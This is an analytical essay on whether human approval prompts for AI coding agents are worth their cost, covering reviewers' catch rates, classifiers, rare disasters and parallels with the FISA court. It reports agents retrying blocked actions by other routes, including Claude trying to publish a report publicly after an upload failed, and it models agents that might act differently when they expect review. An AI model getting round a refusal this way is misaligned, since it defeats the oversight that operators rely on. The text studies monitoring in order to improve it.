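The approval step costs $1,689 in both cases. When a harmful action costs $5,000 on average, the reviewers catch four times as many as they need to break even, even though they miss 86% of them. When it costs $500, the same decisions lose money. The step breaks even at an average loss of about $1,240. The approval rate stays at 97% because it doesn't depend on how much damage a command would do.

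A company can also use the break-even catch rate to work out how precisely it needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers caught 7 out of 50 planted requests, the 90% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 7% to 25%. Although wide, this range lies entirely between 3.4% and 33.8%, so 50 planted requests would be enough to decide either case. A company whose break-even rate was 15% would need a much larger test.

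### What a prompt costs

A developer may need only five seconds to read a short command and click, but the prompt can also interrupt other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that ask a busy person questions, with separate costs for the interruption, the time needed to answer, and the delay while the task stays unfinished. *k* should include all three. If developers in the example also lost 25 seconds returning to their previous train of thought after each prompt, reviewing would cost $8,333 instead of $1,389. The break-even catch rate for the $5,000 loss would rise from 3.4% to 17.3%, and the step would lose about $1,800 instead of gaining $5,111. At a 13.6% catch rate, the step is worthwhile only if each prompt takes less than about 23 seconds in total.

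Nobody has published a measurement of *k* for Claude Code. Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. If fewer interruptions caused that increase, prompts slow people down by far more than the seconds spent reading them. But people chose whether to use auto mode, and those who already shipped a lot of code may have been the most eager to switch.

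However, the example may overstate the cost of rejecting harmless requests. It assumes that each such rejection wastes $1, but some stop work that the user didn't want. If each rejection saved $1 instead, total costs would fall to $1,089 and the break-even catch rate to 2.2%.

Slower review can be worth more than faster review if it catches enough. The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 33.2 seconds per decision with the consequence design, against 16.3 with the short description. Suppose they made the same decisions at the same speed on the 10,000 prompts in the example:

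| | Short description | Consequence design |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Catch rate | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Total cost | $5,360 | $10,640 |
| Net value at an average loss of $5,000 | +$17,100 | +$27,300 |
| Net value at an average loss of $500 | −$3,100 | −$6,800 |

The more informative prompt doubles the cost. It pays for itself when a harmful action costs $5,000, but increases the loss when the action costs $500. Both designs do better than the hurried reviewers at the higher figure and worse at the lower one. The volunteers would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests when there are so few of them, but the direction of the trade-off would be the same as long as the better design kept most of its advantage.

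### Human review compared with a classifier

The calculation so far compares the approval step with no check at all. A company that can use a classifier has to ask what human approval would add to it.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier and the testers judged the same planted commands, so their decisions can be compared directly. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtracting from the totals gives the number of commands that both stopped and the number that both allowed.

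| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the classifier missed (6 of 116). If their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. With so few cases, the true rate behind that 5% could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

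In the example with a $5,000 loss, human review was worth $5,111 compared with no check. Suppose a classifier already runs, and people review everything it allows. Their review would still cost nearly $1,689, but it would catch only 6 more of every 1,053 harmful requests. At that rate, it would prevent about $285 of harm and lose roughly $1,400. It would break even only if the average harmful action caused a loss of nearly $30,000.

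Replacing the classifier with people would be worse still, because they would catch 75 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests, which adds about $37,700 of damage per 10,000 prompts. The classifier also uses few extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each action.

These results apply to hurried reviewers and obvious dangers. In this example, human reviewers would have to catch about 31% of what the classifier misses to justify adding them. A user who knows the company's production systems might manage that, especially when the classifier has mistaken something they said for consent, because they know what they agreed to. To find out whether human review adds anything, a company should therefore plant dangerous requests that its classifier has allowed, because reviewers' overall catch rate can be a poor guide to how many of those they catch.

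### Reviewing some prompts and not others

An approval step can be worth keeping even if most of its prompts are not worth reviewing. Suppose the 10,000 prompts in the example consist of 9,000 routine ones, one of which is harmful, and 1,000 risky ones, nine of which are harmful. At a loss of $5,000 per harmful request, reviewing the risky prompts gains about $5,950, while reviewing the routine ones loses $840. Dropping the routine prompts would raise the value of the step from $5,111 to about $5,950, even if reviewers were no more attentive to the remaining prompts. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a category of prompts is worth reviewing if more than about one in 4,000 is harmful.

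*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the general version for a model that can pass cases to a person. If the person has time for only a fixed number of cases, the best policy is to send them the cases where review has the largest expected benefit and to stop when that benefit reaches zero, so each additional review is worth less than the one before. This requires software that ranks requests by risk before anyone looks at them. Among the approval methods that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares, only this kind of screening is claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and the paper found no product that used it.

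Errors that build on each other strengthen the case for review. If an agent deletes the wrong configuration file and nobody notices, its next 20 actions may rest on the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple cost model. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each is below that cost. With one set of assumed values, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the harm is a third of the cost of review, and 92% when it is four fifths.

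But the model treats every reviewed action as safe, which is far from what the planted tests found. With a catch rate of 13.6% and errors that don't spread, review would be worthwhile only if the expected harm per action were more than seven times the cost of review.

### Rare disasters

The value formula uses an average loss, but losses from agents' mistakes are probably very uneven. On the severity scale Anthropic used to grade sessions, the lowest score covers overwriting a scratch file and the highest covers leaking a company's entire source code. The classifier stopped one incident inside Anthropic in which Claude had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs (the processors used to train AI models) during training jobs.

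Suppose 999 out of 1,000 harmful actions cost $500 each and the other costs $4.5 million. The average is about $5,000, so the approval step in the example is worth having. But a team that answers 10,000 prompts faces ten harmful requests, and 99 out of 100 such teams will never see the $4.5 million loss. Those 99 teams would calculate an average loss of $500 from their records and conclude that the step loses money. When a few disasters account for most of the expected loss, past losses are a poor basis for estimating *L*.

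Because losses are uneven, it also matters which harmful requests reviewers catch. If they catch 13.6% of the requests overall but half of the disasters, the step prevents about $23,200 of harm per 10,000 prompts instead of $6,800. If they miss every disaster, it prevents only $680. A company should therefore weight each kind of harmful request by its likely cost when it calculates a catch rate. Players of scalex.dev's browser game were much better at spotting obvious destruction than attempts to read passwords. Reviewers like them could be worth much more to a company that mainly fears deleted data than to one that mainly fears leaks.

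The formula also treats one loss of $4.5 million as equivalent to 9,000 losses of $500. Raiffa and Schlaifer's method of adding up gains and costs in money works only if each extra dollar matters equally across the whole range of outcomes. That may hold for a large corporation but not for a startup that a single disaster would bankrupt. The startup has good reason to pay more than the expected loss for protection.

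Some organizations set a limit on their expected losses instead of weighing each check against its cost. In an example in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a system handles 1,644 cases a day, and checks have to stop 75% of the expected harm to keep annual losses within the limit. Reviewers who stop 85% of the harm in the cases they see would have to review 1,451 cases a day. If an automated check selects their cases, it has to flag at least 88% of the harmful ones, since 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.75. Reviewers who catch 13.6% could not meet this limit even if they saw every case, although they might still save far more than they cost.

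### Actions that people can undo

For a reversible action, *L* is only the cost of undoing it. Suppose a developer can undo a bad edit in two minutes, at a cost of $3.33. Even if one edit in 100 were bad and the reviewer caught every bad one, reviewing would save about 3 cents per prompt but cost 14 cents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people continue to review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact.

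This works only if somebody notices the damage in time to reverse it. A developer can restore a deleted file from version control, but not uncommitted work, which version control has not yet recorded. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. That would help reviewers spend their time on the requests with the highest *L*.

### Agents that try again

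The formula assumes that a rejection prevents the whole loss. But as Salerno and colleagues point out, agents look for another way to finish the task after a rejection, and the alternative may do as much damage or more. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

Suppose an agent in the example always tries a harmful action a second time, using a different command, and the reviewer again has a 13.6% chance of catching it. The reviewer then prevents the harm only by rejecting both attempts, which happens 1.8% of the time. The step now prevents about $925 of harm instead of $6,800, which is less than the step costs.

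That is a pessimistic case, because someone who has just rejected a dangerous command would probably recognize a second attempt. In Claude Code, a rejection without a comment also ends the agent's turn. Anthropic says that auto mode lets the agent continue after a block but instructs it to find a safer path rather than a way around the decision. It also says that auto mode hands control to a person after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session. Letting the agent continue also keeps *d* low when the classifier blocks something harmless, because the agent usually needs only one retry.

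### Why the harm share matters most

The harm share affects the result more than any other quantity a company is likely to be unsure of. The table repeats the example with a $5,000 loss and changes only *p*.

| Harm share (*p*) | Net value of 10,000 prompts | Break-even catch rate | Approval rate |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| 1 in 100 | +$66,300 | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | +$5,100 | 3.4% | 97.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$1,000 | 33.8% | 97.0% |
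| 1 in 100,000 | −$1,600 | 338% | 97.0% |

The harm prevented is proportional to *p*, while the costs hardly change with it. In the first row, the step would be worth its cost even if reviewers caught only one harmful request in 300. In the last row, it would not be worth its cost even if they caught every one. The catch rate matters too, but a planted test can measure it fairly well. Anthropic's 13.6% has a sampling error of about two percentage points, which changes the $6,800 of prevented harm by only about $1,000.

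In the formula, a tenfold error in *L* has the same effect as a tenfold error in *p*, but *p* is harder to estimate. A company can estimate the cost of losing a particular database, and it can reduce that cost by keeping backups. To estimate *p*, it has to find harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones, and *p* changes whenever the company adopts a new agent or adds a filter.

Raiffa and Schlaifer showed how much the estimated rate of harmful requests depends on the analyst's prior beliefs when a large sample contains none. Suppose two analysts check 10,000 requests and find nothing harmful. The first initially considered every possible rate equally likely, and now expects about one harmful request in 10,000. The second was fairly sure the rate was close to either zero or 100%, and now expects one in a million. With the reviewers in the example, the first analyst would keep the approval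 step if the average loss exceeded about $12,400, while the second would require about $1.2 million. If the sample had contained 20 harmful requests, their estimates would have been nearly the same, at 0.21% and 0.20%.

Raiffa and Schlaifer stressed that a decision about whether to gather any evidence always depends heavily on such prior beliefs. A company deciding whether to introduce an approval step for a new agent is making such a decision. It can improve its estimate of *p* by having judges examine a sample of requests, which would also help it measure the catch rate.

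The harm share may also affect the catch rate, if the prevalence effect applies to permission prompts. A company that overestimates *p* tenfold would then overestimate the harm its reviewers prevent by even more, unless it had measured their catch rate under ordinary conditions.

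## Effects of an approval step that rejections do not record

The only benefit the value formula includes is the harm that rejections prevent. But an approval step can change what happens even when reviewers reject almost nothing. People who expect a review may drop their worst requests or improve them. Reviewers may change a request instead of rejecting it. They may also approve a request and, because they now know about it, step in later. An approval step can also do harm that the approval rate doesn't show, for example by giving people false confidence.

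### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how hard such effects are to judge from outside. Congress created it in 1978 to rule on government requests for wiretaps and searches in foreign intelligence cases. Its eleven judges work in secret and normally hear only from the government. Agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97% (Clarke, 2014, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*).

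Critics treated the rate as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. The law professor Laura Donohue told a Senate committee that the rate raised a "serious question" about whether the court was doing its job.

Clarke replies that the government chooses which applications to file. An application takes time, and a weak one embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. After thousands of applications, those lawyers also know what the judges will accept, so they have little reason to file one that will fail.

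Suppose an agency wants to wiretap 1,000 people, and the law allows it for 900 of them. If the court is strict, the agency files only the 900 requests it expects the court to approve. If the court approves everything, the agency files all 1,000. Both courts approve 100% of requests, but the strict one prevents 100 illegal wiretaps. Clarke concludes that even a reform that satisfied every critic might leave the approval rate unchanged.

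Deterrence of this kind lowers the harm share before the reviewer sees any requests. If a step deterred every harmful request, the value formula would show only the step's costs. But requesters hold back only if they expect a refusal. If reviewers miss most planted requests, experienced requesters will eventually learn that they can get bad requests through.

Clarke's theory predicts similar approval rates wherever judges hear only one side, and the figures fit. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 ordinary wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 requests in one year for searches that the police would reveal only later. The figures would also fit if all these judges approved requests without scrutiny. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible, but says it counts against one-sided hearings in general, not this court in particular.

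### Changing a request instead of refusing it

Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, explained in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court's official approval rate covers only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least a week before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The staff then tell the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The approval rate does not include dropped applications.

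Walton reported that between July and September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. The court had just begun to count such changes.

Official reports now include both kinds of count. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court had approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them. It also gave the courts' own figures, which start from the proposed applications and include physical searches:

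| Outcome in 2025 | Proposed applications | Share |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Granted without substantive changes | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court approved every final application for electronic surveillance, but changed or refused at least part of 100 of the 257 proposals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles these figures, counts a modification as substantive if, for example, the court shortens the surveillance or requires extra reports on it. The office leaves out cases in which the government only added facts to its application, so the figures understate how often the court's questions led to changes in an application.

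### Why changes do not prove scrutiny

Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, took the 24.4% as proof that the court was not a rubber stamp, in a press release reproduced in Vote Smart's *FISA Court* (2013). Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) objected that the court collected the figure after the public controversy had begun and had no earlier figures for comparison. Walton thought the three months were typical, but conceded that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change is substantial and whether the court caused it. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, wrote that critics could still object to the 76% of applications that passed unchanged.

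A modification rate is as ambiguous as a rejection rate. In 2024, the court granted about 74% of proposed applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches without substantive changes, compared with 61% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them weaker drafts.

Reviewers can also improve the wording of a request without checking its facts. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) notes that the court relies on the government's word that its facts are sound. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file of evidence for every factual claim in an application. The auditors sampled 29 approved applications and found that the FBI had broken this rule in every one. The Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors in those applications,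 four of which it considered material. Lawfare, a national security publication, described the errors as mostly technical and said that none had affected a ruling. Even so, judges who changed a quarter of the applications could have been careful about the law and still missed false statements of fact.

One-sided hearings can also hide legal errors. *What Went Wrong with the FISA Court*, published by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticizes the court's 2006 decision to let the government collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The judge heard no opposing argument and wrote no opinion, and nobody was in a position to appeal. That single approval affected millions of people, so it may have mattered more than thousands of routine ones. The criticism would be just as strong if the court rejected half of all applications.

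### Would an AI agent hold back?

Clarke's explanation depends on requesters who lose something when a request is rejected and who know what the reviewer will accept. Neither condition clearly holds for a coding agent. Government lawyers risk their reputations, and Lin suspects that their performance reviews count rejected applications. A coding agent has no career to protect and can easily try again. Its requests are usually automatic, because the software shows a prompt whenever an action needs permission. The agent may have no information about whether a person, a rule or nobody will check a command, and it may start the next session with no record of earlier rejections.

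Review could still influence what an agent attempts. A rejection and the reviewer's explanation become part of the text the model works from, which may steer it away from similar commands later in the session. A developer tired of rejecting the same command can add a standing instruction against it. A programmer who has to approve every command may also limit what the agent can do, for example by not giving it access to a live database.

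Anthropic reports that when its classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. This shows how the agent responds to a refusal, but not whether it avoids dangerous actions because it expects one. Expecting a review could even lead the model to propose riskier commands, if it assumes somebody will stop the bad ones. Anyone who defends permission prompts as a deterrent therefore needs evidence from agents, because the behavior of lawyers is a poor guide to how agents behave.

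### Steering the work and following it

Modification applies to agents more easily than deterrence does. If a reviewer of Claude Code approves a command but adds a comment that changes what the agent does next, the approval rate includes the approval but not the change. If the reviewer rejects the command with a comment and then approves the agent's better version, the records show one rejection and one approval for a single correction. A company could report these cases separately, much as the courts report modified orders.

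Some programmers say in online discussions that they keep manual approval for reasons other than safety. One wants to stop the agent from wasting money on features nobody requested, and admits to checking only that the work is heading in roughly the right direction, without reading the commands. Another accepts slower progress to understand the code as it changes. A third says that because he was watching an agent work, he noticed it trying to connect to a production server.

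These comments show that prompts can be useful to people who reject very little. A programmer might approve ten commands, realize from the tenth that the agent has misunderstood the task, and stop the session. The record would contain ten approvals and no rejections. But the comments are anonymous and unverified, and the people who post them may not be typical, so the comments cannot show how often prompts lead to a useful correction.

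People can also follow the work without approving each step. One of the programmers lets the agent explore the code in auto mode, reads the full transcript afterward, and approves only the edits by hand. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review for work that touches other teams. If a transcript keeps people as well informed as prompts do, keeping them informed justifies interrupting them only when they need to step in before an action runs.

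### False assurance

An approval step can make a system less safe if people trust it too much. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, let 864 through. A sandbox that stopped 90% would let 100 through. If a company skips the sandbox because a person reviews every action, 764 more harmful actions get through. The value formula doesn't count this loss because it compares the approval step with having no check at all.

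Willison writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps "is clearly not going to result in safe behavior". A company that agrees can prepare for missed dangers with backups and restricted access. A company that instead takes a long list of approvals as evidence that someone checked the work risks false assurance.

Adding approvers does not necessarily help. Before a surveillance application reached the court, FBI supervisors and lawyers, Justice Department lawyers and the Attorney General or a deputy all had to approve it. A supervisor also had to certify that the evidence file supported every factual claim. The Office of the Inspector General found that the files generally contained no evidence of how thorough this check had been. The FBI later found that, for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 files were missing, destroyed or incomplete. Each approver in such a chain can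 reasonably assume that somebody else has checked the facts, and the signatures make the application look more reliable than it is.

### Blaming the person who clicked

When an approved action does damage, the record shows who approved it. That person may have had no realistic chance of seeing the danger. In the `report.csv` scenario by Hossain and colleagues, for example, the short prompt did not reveal that the file held raw invoices. An investigator who looked only at the approval would still conclude that the user had authorized the leak.

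Blaming the user would be unfair and could keep the company from fixing the cause. If managers treat the incident as one person's carelessness, they may order more training and leave the uninformative prompt unchanged. Reviewers who expect blame may start rejecting harmless requests to protect themselves, which would lower the approval rate and might look like better oversight.

Personal responsibility gives someone who will have to answer for a deleted database a good reason to read the command first. This helps only if the prompt shows the danger and the reviewer has time to look for it. Anthropic says that frequent prompts place "the review burden on users". A company that makes people responsible for so many decisions should be able to show, with a planted test, that a careful person could make them correctly.

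### Driving people to switch the checks off

Prompts can annoy people so much that they remove the protection. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely. Anthropic calls turning off every prompt "unsafe in most situations".

Anthropic reports that about a quarter of interactive sessions skip the prompts. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, reviewers who catch 13.6% of the harmful requests they see catch only 10.2% of all harmful actions. The prompts do not cause all of this loss, because some people would have turned off any check, and others skip prompts only inside a sandbox. The loss the prompts do cause depends on how many people turned them off but would have kept a less intrusive check.

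### Removing the step at random

A company could measure these effects by randomly choosing which developers get permission prompts. It would have to do this where mistakes are reversible, and record what the agents attempt as well as what goes wrong. Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto mode sessions cannot replace such an experiment, because users chose their own mode.

In an invented example, two groups of agents each complete 10,000 similar tasks, one without approval prompts and one with them. Without prompts, agents attempt 20 harmful actions, all of which do damage. With prompts, they attempt 14, of which reviewers reject 2 and 12 do damage. The approval step prevented eight harmful actions, but only two were recorded as rejections. The agents never attempted the other six, either because they held back or because people steered them away in time.

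Two more groups could help separate these explanations. In one, the company would tell the agents that a person will review their actions, although nobody does. If these agents attempted fewer harmful actions than those in the group without prompts, that would suggest that agents hold back when they expect review. In the other, people would watch a live log and could stop the agent, but would not have to approve anything. If they prevented as much damage as people with prompts, being able to follow the work would be enough.

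The company should compare the groups as it originally assigned them, even if some developers later turn their prompts off. Otherwise, it would leave out the harm that occurs when prompts lead developers to disable them. It should also assign whole teams to each group and record whether they keep backups and use sandboxes, since a team that feels protected by prompts may neglect both. To study blame, researchers could give managers identical accounts of an accident, except that only half mention that an employee had clicked "approve", and compare whom the managers hold responsible.

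The main obstacle is again that harm is rare. With 10,000 tasks in each group, a difference between 20 and 12 harmful actions could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 40,000 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Testing whether agents hold back is easier, because researchers can run thousands of simulated tasks that tempt the agent to do something harmful and vary only what it is told about the reviewer.
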